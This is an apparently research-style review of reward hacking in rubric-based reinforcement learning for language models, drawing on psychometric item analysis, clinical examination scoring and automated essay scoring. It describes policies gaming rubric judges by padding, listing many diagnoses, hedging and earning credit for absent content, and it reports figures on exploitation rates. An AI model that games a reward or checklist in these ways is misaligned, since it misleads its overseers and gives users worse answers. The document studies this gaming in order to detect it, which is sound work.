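# Psychometric item analysis as a defence against coverage gaming in rubric rewards

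## Rubric rewards and the basic ideas of item analysis

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks that have no single checkable answer, such as giving medical advice or explaining a question in science. A rubric is a checklist for one prompt, and each line, called a criterion, names something that a good response should contain or avoid. During training, a second language model, called the judge, reads each response and marks every criterion as met or not met. The reward is the share of criteria met, weighted by importance. The model being trained, called the policy, shifts towards responses that received higher rewards.

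A policy can learn to collect rubric points without answering any better. It can list everything a rubric might ask for, or write so vaguely that a lenient judge gives it credit. Examiners see both habits in students, and psychometrics has a set of statistics, called item analysis, for finding test questions that work poorly. Item discrimination measures how well a question separates strong examinees from weak ones. Guessing models estimate how often a weak examinee gets a question right. Differential item functioning occurs when two groups of equal ability have different chances of getting a question right. It is not obvious that these tools can identify the gamed criteria in a rubric, and the first difficulty is how a checklist is converted into a score.

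### From checklist to reward

Two papers of July 2025 set the pattern. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had strong models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical prompts and as many science prompts, working from reference answers. They then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the verdicts of a judge, GPT-4o-mini. Their reward for a response is

R = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

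where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and vⱼ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps R between 0 and 1, so prompts with long and short rubrics count alike. The weights were 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall. Pitfalls have a positive wording ("The response avoids misinformation"), so steering clear of the fault earns the points. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that also allows negative weights: a criterion can describe a fault, and its weight counts towards the reward when the fault does not occur.

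The other paper, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), used checklists to rank pairs of responses. The judge scored each response on each item from 0 to 100, averaged over 25 samples, and the response with the higher weighted average ranked first. The policy then learned from these ranked pairs instead of from the score itself. Rubrics have since grown longer. *RubricHub*, a dataset released by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), covers about 110,000 prompts, with more than 30 criteria per prompt on average in writing and medicine.

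An invented example shows the arithmetic. A parent writes that an eight-week-old baby has a fever. The rubric for this prompt has five criteria, weighted on the scale of Gunjal and colleagues.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to have a doctor see the baby today | 1.0 | met | not met |
| Names warning signs, such as drowsiness or poor feeding | 0.7 | not met | met |
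| Mentions fluids | 0.3 | not met | met |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 0.3 | not met | met |
| Avoids giving a drug dose without knowing the baby's weight | 0.9 | met | met |
| Reward | 3.2 in all | 1.9 / 3.2 = 0.59 | 2.2 / 3.2 = 0.69 |

Response A advises, in two sentences, taking the baby to a doctor today and giving no medicine before then. Response B is a page about fever that ends by suggesting a call to the doctor "if you are worried". B scores higher, although only A contains the advice that matters most. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes this to adding up the criterion scores, which lets easy criteria make up for a missed critical one. If pⱼ is the chance that the policy meets criterion j, the expected reward is the weighted average of the pⱼ. Raising any pⱼ by ten percentage points therefore raises the expected reward by a tenth of that criterion's share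 of the total weight, whether the gain required clinical reasoning or a stock phrase. When two criteria have equal weight, the policy can gain the same reward with less effort by improving on the easier one.

Most of this work turns rewards into updates with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced. The policy samples a group of responses, called rollouts, to the same prompt (16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues). Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose two more rollouts for the feverish baby earn 0.50 and 0.81. The mean is then 0.65, the advantage of Response A is −0.47 and that of Response B is +0.34, so training moves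 the policy away from A and towards B. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage depends entirely on how a rollout compares with others from the same prompt. A criterion that every rollout meets adds the same amount to each reward, so it cancels out of the advantage.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried a variant in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall mark from 1 to 10. This variant did best in their tests, but it doesn't produce the verdicts on single criteria that item analysis needs, so the weighted sum is the relevant case here.

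### Four forms of coverage gaming

Coverage gaming means raising the rubric reward by including more material, or vaguer material, without giving a better answer. The policy need not intend this, because training reinforces whatever raises the reward. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, use terms from information retrieval to explain why it works. The rubric reward measures recall, the share of the wanted content that a response covers, but not precision, the share of the response that is both necessary and correct. A rubric could make up for this with criteria that forbid padding and error, but few do so to any great extent. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria from RubricHub-style rubrics for 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria, which a response meets by containing something, held 90.2% of the weight, and absence-based criteria, which a response meets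 by avoiding something, held 8.6%. They plausibly explain that a rubric writer can list the facts that ought to appear, but hardly all the ways in which an answer can become bloated, misleading or subtly false.

In the mildest form of coverage gaming, the response adds true statements that nobody asked for, and some of them match criteria. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a policy given only the message "My baby has a fever" replied with 10,900 characters. The reply failed both of the physician-written criteria for the case that were not used in training. One of these requires that the referral not get lost in verbose text.

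Exhaustive enumeration becomes more harmful when the list includes wrong content. Such a response names many candidate diagnoses, tests or caveats so that some of them match the rubric, and it loses no points for the wrong ones unless a criterion forbids them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured this incentive before any training, by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scoring them again. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while paraphrasing raised it by about one. Recommending an unwarranted high-risk test changed it by a negligible 0.3. Fact-checking can catch the errors in a list but not the true statements that are unnecessary, so Ryu and colleagues grade every sentence separately for necessity and factual correctness.

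Hedging relies on vagueness instead of volume, using generic, qualified or two-sided statements that a judge can read as meeting a criterion. Response B's "if you are worried" is an example. A lenient judge might accept it as telling the parent to see a doctor, which would raise B's reward from 0.69 to 1. Viswanathan and colleagues saw something similar in the earliest work. In their first experiments, models sometimes produced a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers added a requirement to every checklist, at the maximum weight, that the text address the request directly and without excessive or off-topic information.

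Finally, the judge can give credit for content that is absent. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) calls this vacuous credit and gives the example of a patient who asks how often to attend check-ups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The response says that guidelines differ between regions but asks nothing and gives no schedule, yet the judge marks the criterion as met. One such error can change the sign of a response's advantage. Suppose the judge credited Response B in the table above with naming warning signs when it named none. Correcting that verdict lowers B's reward to 0.47 and the group mean to 0.59, which moves B's advantage from +0.34 to −0.93, so training would discourage the response instead of reinforcing it.

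Hedging and absent content overlap, because the judge usually credits missing content only when the response contains some vaguely related sentence. The more important distinction is between faults of the rubric and faults of the judge. When a response pads or enumerates, every verdict may be right, but the rubric has no criterion that penalises the padding or enumeration. Hedging and omission earn credit through verdicts that are wrong or at least generous. Mahmoud and colleagues isolate the judge's errors by re-marking the same criteria with a reference panel, a set of stronger judges that takes no part in training. They isolate faults of the rubric by asking strong judges for an overall opinion without showing them the rubric. A better judge helps with judging errors but does not fix a badly balanced rubric.

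### Criteria as test items

Grading with a rubric is analogous to marking an examination. A rollout is an examinee, a criterion is a test item, and the judge is the scorer. Meeting a criterion corresponds to answering an item correctly, and the quality of the response corresponds to the examinee's ability. Item response theory, the standard framework for such data, treats that quality as latent, which means that nobody observes it directly and a statistical model infers it from the pattern of verdicts. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) applies this framework to rubrics and trains a policy on the inferred quality.

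The central object is the item curve, which gives the probability P that a response of quality q meets a particular criterion:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(q − b)))

*Item Response Theory*, a review by Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), writes the same curve with an intercept d = −ab in place of b. Quality has no natural unit, so modellers usually fix its average at 0 and its standard deviation at 1. Three invented criteria, all with b = 0, show what the parameters do.

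| Criterion | P at q = −3 | P at q = −1 | P at q = 0 | P at q = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp (a = 2, c = 0) | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Flat (a = 0.3, c = 0) | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Sharp with a floor (a = 2, c = 0.4) | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.93 |

The discrimination a measures how steeply the chance of meeting the criterion rises with quality. The curve's maximum slope is a(1 − c)/4. A verdict on the sharp criterion is strong evidence of whether a response is better or worse than average, while a verdict on the flat one is almost no evidence. The difficulty b is the quality at which the chance is halfway between the guessing floor c and 1, so only very good responses tend to meet a criterion with a large b. The guessing floor is the chance that even a hopeless response gets credit. It is about a quarter for a multiple-choice question with four equally tempting options.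 In a rubric, it would reflect both boilerplate that satisfies a criterion in any context and the judge's generosity, and we cannot separate the two by fitting a curve to the judge's verdicts alone.

Chen and colleagues note that educational models usually take a to be positive, so that better examinees do better on every item, and Yazdani and colleagues build the same condition into their model for rubrics. This assumption is suspect because coverage gaming could produce criteria that good, focused answers meet less often than bloated ones. Such a criterion would have a negative a, which a model that only allows positive values cannot represent. The model from Yazdani and colleagues also has no floor, so credit for absent content would have to show up as something else, such as low difficulty.

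A criterion shows differential item functioning, or DIF, if members of two groups differ in their chance of meeting it even when their quality is equal. Chen and colleagues give the example of a reading test with a passage on a subject that one sex knows more about, where two pupils who read equally well may have unequal chances on that item. A difference in pass rates alone is not evidence of DIF, since one group may be better overall. The comparison must be between members of equal quality, and the measure used to match them is called the matching variable. For rubrics, the natural groups are responses from the policy before and after training. If the later policy mentions fluids far more often than the earlier one in answers of the same quality, it has learned to meet that criterion without a matching gain in its knowledge of fevers.

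### Where the analogy strains

A school test gives the same items to many pupils, but in rubric training most criteria belong to one prompt and are applied only to that prompt's rollouts. Yazdani and colleagues sample eight rollouts per prompt at each step. If a criterion's true pass rate is one half, the rate observed among eight rollouts has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, and a slope is even harder to estimate from the same eight verdicts. Across their datasets and policies, between 52.3% and 80.5% of criteria received the same verdict for every rollout in a group, so their discrimination could not be estimated from that group. Fan and Yoon pool criteria of similar severity when they adjust weights, because errors on any single criterion are too sparse. Yazdani and colleagues instead predict a and b from the wording of the prompt and the criterion. Both methods lose some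 of the detail needed to show that a particular criterion is faulty.

The examinees are also unusual because their whole training consists of passing the test. Psychometricians face a version of this problem when test items leak, and Chen and colleagues mention that a change in an item's estimated properties over time can reveal a leak. In rubric training the leak is deliberate. The policy does not normally read the rubric, but thousands of updates reward it for habits that score well on rubrics, and those habits carry over to prompts it has never seen. A criterion that was difficult and informative in the first week may be easy and uninformative by the third, and estimates of a, b and c become outdated as the policy changes. This drift can help detect gaming, but it is weak evidence on its own because the criteria also become easier for a policy that has genuinely improved.

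Telling improvement from gaming requires a value for q, and in ordinary testing that value comes from the test itself. This works as long as most items are sound. In the example of the feverish baby, long answers might tend to meet the criteria on warning signs, fluids and thermometers together, while some of them left out the instruction to see a doctor today. A model that inferred quality from these verdicts alone would probably show that the criterion on fluids discriminates well and that the criterion on the doctor doesn't fit with the others, because its estimate of quality would really be a measure of thoroughness.

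An outside measure could give the opposite result. In one medical training run, Mahmoud and colleagues asked three frontier models to compare the trained policy with the untrained one. When given the rubric, these judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. A judgment made without the rubric is not automatically right either. In the science experiments of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one such judge preferred the untrained model in about 90% of pairs and another in about 1%. Any figure for discrimination, for the floor or for DIF therefore depends on whether we define "quality" as what the rubric measures or as something outside it.

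## Clinical and essay examinations that rewarded thoroughness

Medical examiners had to choose between these two definitions of quality long before anyone used rubrics to train language models. Once they marked simulated cases action by action, candidates could gain points just by doing more.

### Patient management problems

A patient management problem presents a case on paper. The candidate reads about a patient and selects, from a long list, the tests to order and the treatments to give. Norcini, Swanson and colleagues (1985), in *Reliability, validity and efficiency of multiple choice question and patient management problem*, analysed the cases that the American Board of Internal Medicine used in its certifying examinations from 1980 to 1982, with 7,000 to 8,000 candidates a year. Each case had 30 to 60 options. A committee sorted the options into six categories, typically with these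 weights:

| Category of option | Weight |
|---|---|
| Indicated and essential | +10 |
| Indicated but not essential | +5 |
| Neither indicated nor contraindicated | 0 |
| Not indicated but not harmful | −2 |
| Not indicated and expensive or somewhat dangerous | −6 |
| Not indicated and dangerous | −12 |

The raw score for a case was the sum of the weights of the selected options. Like a rubric reward with negative weights, it penalised unnecessary tests, but the penalty was so small that one essential choice offset five harmless but useless ones. Suppose a candidate thinks that a test is essential with probability p and otherwise merely unnecessary. Ordering it changes the expected score by 10p − 2(1 − p), which is positive whenever p is above one sixth, so the candidate can raise the expected score by ordering many tests that are probably useless.

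By the usual statistics, patient management problems were inefficient but not faulty. Their reliability, on a scale from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (perfect consistency), was between 0.72 and 0.75. Adjusted to four hours of testing, it was 0.63 to 0.70, compared with 0.85 to 0.88 for multiple-choice questions. Norcini and colleagues also compared a strong group of doctors, who had trained in highly regarded programmes and had superior ratings from their directors, with a weak group. The strong group did better on every type of score, including the patient management problems. After correction for unreliability, scores on patient management problems and multiple-choice questions correlated at 0.86 to 0.93, so the two formats measured largely the same thing.

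These figures could not show which options rewarded excessive testing, because Norcini and colleagues calculated no discrimination for single options. They treated each whole case as one item, since selections within a case are not independent. Rubric criteria raise the same difficulty because they all apply to one response.

### Scoring only the critical decisions

The Medical Council of Canada replaced patient management problems in its qualifying examination in 1992. Its *Guidelines for the Development of Key Feature Problems & Test Cases* (2012) explain the new format, which awards points only for a case's key features, meaning the critical steps or those where candidates are most likely to go wrong. The change was partly meant to improve sampling. Performance on one case typically shares less than 10 to 15% of its variance with performance on any other, so an examination needs many cases.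 A half-day examination can fit 30 to 40 short cases but only 10 to 12 patient management problems.

The other motive was to stop testing thoroughness. In a case of knee pain, for example, the key feature might be to consider septic arthritis, a joint infection that new doctors tend to miss. Only that diagnosis earns credit, because points for other sensible diagnoses would obscure whether the candidate had considered it.

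One sample case shows how the scoring deals with exhaustive enumeration. A woman who is 31 weeks pregnant is bleeding without pain. The candidate first names a leading diagnosis, and gets zero for listing more than one. The candidate then selects from 16 actions. The case has four key features, each worth one point, and the score is their average:

- diagnosing placenta previa, in which the placenta lies over or near the cervix
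- avoiding a pelvic examination, which could cause fatal bleeding
- not sending the woman home
- ordering a pelvic ultrasound

Anyone who selects more than six actions gets zero on the last three. Suppose a candidate makes the right diagnosis and then selects all ten actions that the scoring key does not forbid. The limit reduces the score from 1.0 to 0.25. It still leaves room for the ultrasound, an intravenous line and the four blood tests that matter most in a haemorrhage. A list of forbidden actions alone would not have penalised the padding, because syphilis serology does this patient no harm.

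The guidelines also warn against questions that a candidate can answer without reading the case, such as a request to list the complications of diabetes in pregnancy. The equivalent in a rubric is a criterion that stock advice would satisfy for any patient.

In the United States, the National Board of Medical Examiners removed the list of options. *Scoring Computerized Patient Simulations* describes the Board's field tests of 1989 and 1990, in which candidates typed their own requests and a computer matched them against 3,000 recognised actions. The scoring keys listed actions that were essential to take or avoid, with partial credit for timing, order and appropriateness.

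### Checklists against overall ratings

The same dispute arose over the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE. Candidates move between timed stations, each with a simulated patient or a practical task. At each station an examiner can tick off actions on a checklist, which resembles a rubric reward, or judge the whole performance on a global rating scale, which resembles a rubric-free judgment.

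*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) made the best-known case against checklists. At two psychiatry stations, global ratings rose with candidates' expertise, but checklist scores did not. A plausible reason is that experienced clinicians need fewer questions to reach the same conclusion, and a checklist gives them no credit for the questions they skip.

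Regehr and colleagues (1998) had earlier found similar results when they tested 53 surgical residents, with one to six years of training, at eight stations with models of operations. At each station, one surgeon completed a checklist followed by a global rating, and another gave only a global rating. Checklist scores explained 58% of the variance in the residents' level of training, and adding the same surgeon's global rating raised this to 71%. The ratings were also more reliable across stations, at 0.89 and 0.85 against 0.79 for the checklists. However, the checklists did measure a good deal of skill, and an examiner who had no ratings for comparison would have had little reason to worry about a reliability of 0.79.

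Later evidence was more favourable to checklists. *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) covered 45 studies of simulated tasks with 1,819 trainees. Checklist scores and global ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 across the 16 studies that reported it. They usually distinguished levels of training about equally well, although global ratings tended to do better when there was a difference. Agreement between raters was slightly higher for checklists (0.81) than for global ratings (0.78).

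The review has two weaknesses as evidence about coverage gaming. In 39 of the 45 studies, the same person completed both scales, so the correlation may partly reflect that person's impression carrying over from one scale to the other. Nearly all the tasks were also technical, and Ilgen and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to cognitive tasks.

Wood and Pugh (2019) reply more directly to Hodges and colleagues. They compared internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years at 27 stations, over three rounds of an examination. There was only one station where ratings rose with training and checklist scores did not. Both rose equally at 13 stations. The result that Hodges and colleagues found at two psychiatry stations therefore does not hold for clinical work in general, and a well-made checklist can track expertise.

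The type of task probably explains some of the disagreement. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of ultrasound heart scans, reported median checklist scores of 110 for interns, 264 for residents and 307 for consultants. A complete scan requires many separate views and measurements, so thoroughness is a large part of the skill. In a psychiatric interview or a reply to a worried parent, skill also involves deciding what to leave out. Coverage gaming is most likely to go unnoticed in tasks like these, which make up much of what rubrics now reward.

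### What item-total correlations would have shown

The traditional measure of discrimination is the item-total correlation, which is the correlation between success on one item and the score on all the others. It needs no outside measure of quality, which makes it attractive for rubrics. In the clinical studies, though, the case against checklists came from comparing them with experience or an examiner's overall judgment. Hodges and colleagues saw a problem because they knew which candidates had more experience.

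Statistics based on scores alone gave mixed results. Cunnington, Neville and Norman (1996), in *The risks of thoroughness*, assessed 39 medical students with detailed checklists and 57 others with a single global rating at each of the same eight stations. The two methods had the same reliability and the same correlation with a multiple-choice test. They suggested that global ratings may still be superior, but based this on an argument about validity, not on these figures. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, the checklist had poor reliability and correlated at only 0.19 with the global rating of the same 144 candidates. The poor reliability was a warning about the checklist as a whole, but it did not show that thoroughness was the cause.

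Consistency can also be low when the items are sound. Ilgen and colleagues found an average reliability across stations of 0.69 for checklists and 0.80 for global ratings. They suspect that part of the gap arose because each station had its own checklist, while the rating scale stayed the same. Rubrics also change with every prompt, so their scores may be less consistent for the same reason.

When examiners did use item discrimination, they found a different fault. *Reliability and Discriminant Validity of a Checklist for Surgical Scrubbing* reports that two items, for putting on the right and left gloves, had to be removed because every participant completed them. Such items don't distinguish between participants, but they give no one an advantage.

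The item-total correlation misleads when the total mainly measures thoroughness, as it might in the case of the feverish baby. For example, a hypothetical station has a checklist of ten routine questions and one decisive one. Half the candidates are thorough juniors and half are experts who ask few questions. Within each group, success on one item is independent of success on the others.

| | Juniors who meet it | Experts who meet it | Correlation with the other items | Correlation with expertise |
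|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each routine question | 90% | 50% | +0.33 | −0.44 |
| The decisive question | 40% | 90% | −0.44 | +0.52 |

The juniors score 9.4 out of 11 on average and the experts 5.9. Each routine question appears to discriminate well, because candidates who ask one tend to ask the rest. The decisive question has a negative item-total correlation, so an examiner who followed the usual rule of deleting the worst item would remove the only one that favours experts. Correlating the items with expertise instead of total score reverses every sign. If decisive questions had outnumbered routine ones, the total would have measured expertise, and item-total correlations would have flagged the routine questions instead. Presence-based criteria dominate RubricHub-style rubrics, so routine items may well outnumber decisive ones there, although many of these criteria do require important content.

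Examiners can look for the fault by comparing checklist scores with global grades. Pell, Homer and Fuller, in *Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs*, studied the gap between the two as a measure of a station's quality. A large gap shows which stations to review, but not whether the checklist or the examiner is at fault.

### Essays written to deceive a scoring program

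Machine scoring of essays is closer to rubric training, because the scorer is a program and a writer can target its weaknesses. E-rater, a program from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), scores essays from measurable features such as vocabulary, grammar and organisation. In *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), 27 people, including students, linguistics professors and assessment specialists, read a description of the program and wrote 63 essays to try to fool it. E-rater and two human readers scored the essays from 1 to 6.

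The writers expected e-rater to overrate 30 of the essays, and it overrated 26, including 20 by at least one point and three by at least three points. The most effective tricks were repeating the same paragraphs several times and repeating one paragraph with small changes of wording. Rambling and faulty logic also worked if the essay contained relevant words and complex sentences. Only 10 of the 24 essays that the writers expected e-rater to underrate scored too low.

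Agreement with human raters, the usual check on a scoring program, had revealed little of this. On essays students wrote in good faith, e-rater came within one point of a human rater 93% of the time. On the essays of Powers and colleagues, that fell to about 65%, and e-rater's scores correlated with each reader's at about 0.4, compared with 0.82 between the two readers. These essays were designed to cause errors, so the figures don't measure how often real candidates cheat, but they show that high agreement on honest work is weak evidence of agreement on work written to game the scorer.

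ETS responded with filters. According to a 2014 chapter by Powers and colleagues, later versions of e-rater flag this kind of repetition and send the essay to a human. Perelman's *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* describes a program that generates incoherent prose containing the features scoring engines reward. Its essays received high scores from several engines, and ETS researchers then built a flag for them too. Such filters catch strategies that someone has already discovered.

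The testing literature calls such methods construct-irrelevant response strategies. *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)* (Bejar, Flor and colleagues, 2014) uses the term for ways of responding that can raise a score without more of the construct, the trait that a test should measure. Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, argue that examiners must investigate and manage automated scoring's susceptibility to these strategies as more depends on the scores. A patent by Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019), *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines*, describes a direct test in which a set of responses is scored, altered according to a gaming strategy, and scored again. The edits to 300 clinical answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* follow the same logic. Such an experiment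 avoids the main weakness of an item-total correlation because the tester knows what changed in each response and does not have to infer its quality from the scores.

ETS also found a fault in e-rater by comparing scores across countries. E-rater and human raters gave nearly the same average score for most countries, but e-rater scored essays from mainland China more than half a standard deviation higher than human raters did. Further research suggested that the program penalised grammatical errors too lightly, gave too much weight to length and sometimes gave too little to content. The comparison resembles a DIF analysis with human ratings as the matching variable, and it worked because those ratings came from outside the program. ETS decided to use e-rater only to check a human rater's score, rather than average the two, and called in a second human rater when they disagreed.

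Language models may be harder to fool than e-rater was. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a scoring system based on language models against irrelevant features of responses. They were optimistic about future systems, provided that designers keep in mind the trait they intend to measure. Rubric training tests a judge more severely, because a policy explores far more strategies than a tester who chooses a few in advance.

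## Medical and science models trained on rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the AI company Scale AI, measured what a policy learns when it explores in this way for several hundred updates. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct twice on medical prompts and twice on science prompts. The two runs in each domain differed only in the judge, which was weak in one and strong in the other.

### Four training runs

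The prompts and rubrics came from RubricHub, with 12,519 medical prompts for training and 1,391 for testing, and 19,806 science prompts for training and 2,201 for testing. Li and colleagues, who generated the dataset automatically, call it highly discriminative because its scores clearly separate larger models from smaller ones. The rubrics looked sound as whole tests before anyone trained on them.

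To choose the judges, Mahmoud and colleagues had several candidates mark the untrained model's responses to 1,000 prompts in each domain. They then compared the candidates' verdicts with the majority verdict of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which served as a reference panel.

| Judge and domain | Agrees with panel | Gives credit wrongly | Withholds credit wrongly |
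|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

GPT-4o-mini was the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B the strong one. The weak judge is a realistic choice because it is cheap and because Gunjal and colleagues also used it. In science, its errors in the policy's favour outnumber its errors against the policy by more than four to one.

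All the judges followed the same marking instructions. A response must meet every part of a criterion, but if the criterion introduces examples with "such as", "for example" or "including", the response need not contain all of them. A response that names only one example can therefore earn full credit without any mistake by the judge.

### The exploitation rate

A rising reward could mean that the policy is improving, that it is exploiting the judge's errors, or both. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked only at credit that the policy had just gained. Every 25 updates, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts, and they calculated the exploitation rate in three steps:

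1. Find the criteria that the training judge credits now but did not credit at the previous checkpoint.
2. Among these, find the ones that all three panel members reject.
3. Divide the total weight of the rejected criteria by the total weight of all the newly credited ones.

In a hypothetical continuation of the feverish baby example, the judge has already credited the policy with mentioning fluids. At the next checkpoint, the judge also credits the warning signs (weight 0.7), the thermometer (0.3) and the instruction to see a doctor today (1.0), although the response only suggests a call "if you are worried". If the whole panel rejects only the verdict on seeing a doctor, the exploitation rate for this prompt is 1.0 / 2.0, or 50%. The fluids don't count because that credit isn't new.

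With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the credit the policy was gaining was credit that no panel member would have given. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. These figures are conservative because a case counts only if every panel member would have withheld the credit.

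The rate is an imperfect measure of learning because it could rise even if the policy had learned no new way to fool the judge. Responses differ from one sample to the next, so some criteria gain credit at each checkpoint by chance, and an erratic judge adds more of these chance credits. As real gains run out, chance credits make up a larger share of the new ones. But chance alone would not keep pushing the total reward up, because the policy would lose as many credits as it gained. In the medical run, the weak judge's reward kept rising almost to the end. The reference reward, which applies the same formula to the panel's unanimous verdicts, rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by update 250 and had fallen to 0.36 by update 450.

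Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Both earned higher reference rewards than the 7-billion-parameter model, but their exploitation rates were no better, also starting near 39% and rising by about 25 points.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same divergence with newer models. Their study is not fully independent of the first, since it also comes largely from Scale AI and the two share an author. They trained Qwen3-8B on RubricHub's medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tested it on the hard subset of HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. GPT-4o-mini's score for the model rose to 72%, while the score from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. In science, on a different benchmark,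 the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak. Model size mattered more than in the first study. Late in medical training, the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited and the stronger judge rejected was 40.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 57.6% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

### HealthBench and the effect of length

Mahmoud and colleagues also used 1,000 HealthBench conversations as an outside check. The policy's score under the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by update 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. Its score under the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed near that level.

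They took this as confirmation that the strong judge had produced a better policy. But HealthBench is itself a rubric, and longer answers tend to score higher on rubrics. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) shows this without any training. Its researchers asked two models for concise, default or detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. Median length rose from 506 to 1,905 characters for one model and from 824 to 2,519 for the other, and both models' scores rose too.

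Some evaluators now correct for length. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula

adjusted score = s − c(ℓ − 2000)

where s is the raw score between 0 and 1, ℓ is the length of the answer in characters, and c is a constant that depends on the version of HealthBench. The correction can change a ranking. On the hard subset, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol had nearly equal raw scores of 38.3 and 38.6 out of 100, but adjusted scores of 32.0 and 41.2. *MeditronFO* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to the full benchmark, at 1.47 points per 500 characters. For one 70-billion-parameter model, it reduced the gain from medical fine-tuning from 10.0 points to 4.6.

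The strong-judge policy's answers on HealthBench grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. Adjusting for length at the rate in *MeditronFO* would shrink its improvement from 9.6 points to about 5.5. A real gain probably remains, but a good part of the measured improvement may be credit for length. The decline under the weak judge is harder to attribute to length, because the policy's answers to the test prompts grew even longer in that run, which should have raised its score.

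### How the judges went wrong

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the explanations from the training judge and the panel, and wrote one sentence describing the structure of the error without mentioning its subject. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into types.

| Type of error | Share of cases | What the judge did |
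|---|---|---|
| Missing conjunct | 32.9% | Accepted one part of a criterion that requires two |
| Incomplete enumeration | about 3% | Accepted fewer items than the criterion requires |
| Inferred content | 17.9% | Credited a claim that the response never states |
| Missing support | 16.6% | Accepted a claim without the required reason or qualifier |
| Concept substitution | about 8% | Accepted a related but different concept |
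| Topical alignment | 21.1% | Accepted anything on the right topic |

In incomplete enumeration, the response lists too little and the judge still gives credit, which is nearly the opposite of exhaustive enumeration. Hedging exploits the topical alignment error, since a generic remark about doctors is on the right topic for a criterion about urgent referral. Inferred content is the vacuous credit that Fan and Yoon tested for by deleting the required content from responses.

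The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect limits of rubric marking in general, not one model's weaknesses. The mix of criteria could also explain part of this stability. All the runs used rubrics from the same source, and if many criteria have two parts, errors over a missing part will be common whichever judge is used. The share of each error type therefore doesn't show which kind of criterion is most error-prone. Many of these errors can still be traced to a criterion's wording, so a rubric writer could split a two-part criterion before training, without waiting for statistics on it.

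### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

The reversal mentioned earlier occurred in the medical run with the strong judge, so a weak judge cannot explain it. The panel compared answers to 500 prompts and rated each pair in both orders. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric and the untrained model on 78.4% without it.

The two kinds of judgment conflicted on most individual prompts as well. Leaving out ties, the majority verdicts on 432 prompts fell as follows:

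| | Untrained model better without the rubric | Trained policy better without the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model better with the rubric | 51 | 8 |
| Trained policy better with the rubric | 304 | 69 |

On 304 prompts (70%), the same panel favoured the trained policy when judging with the rubric and the untrained model when judging without it. The ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained answers scored lower.

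| Dimension | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
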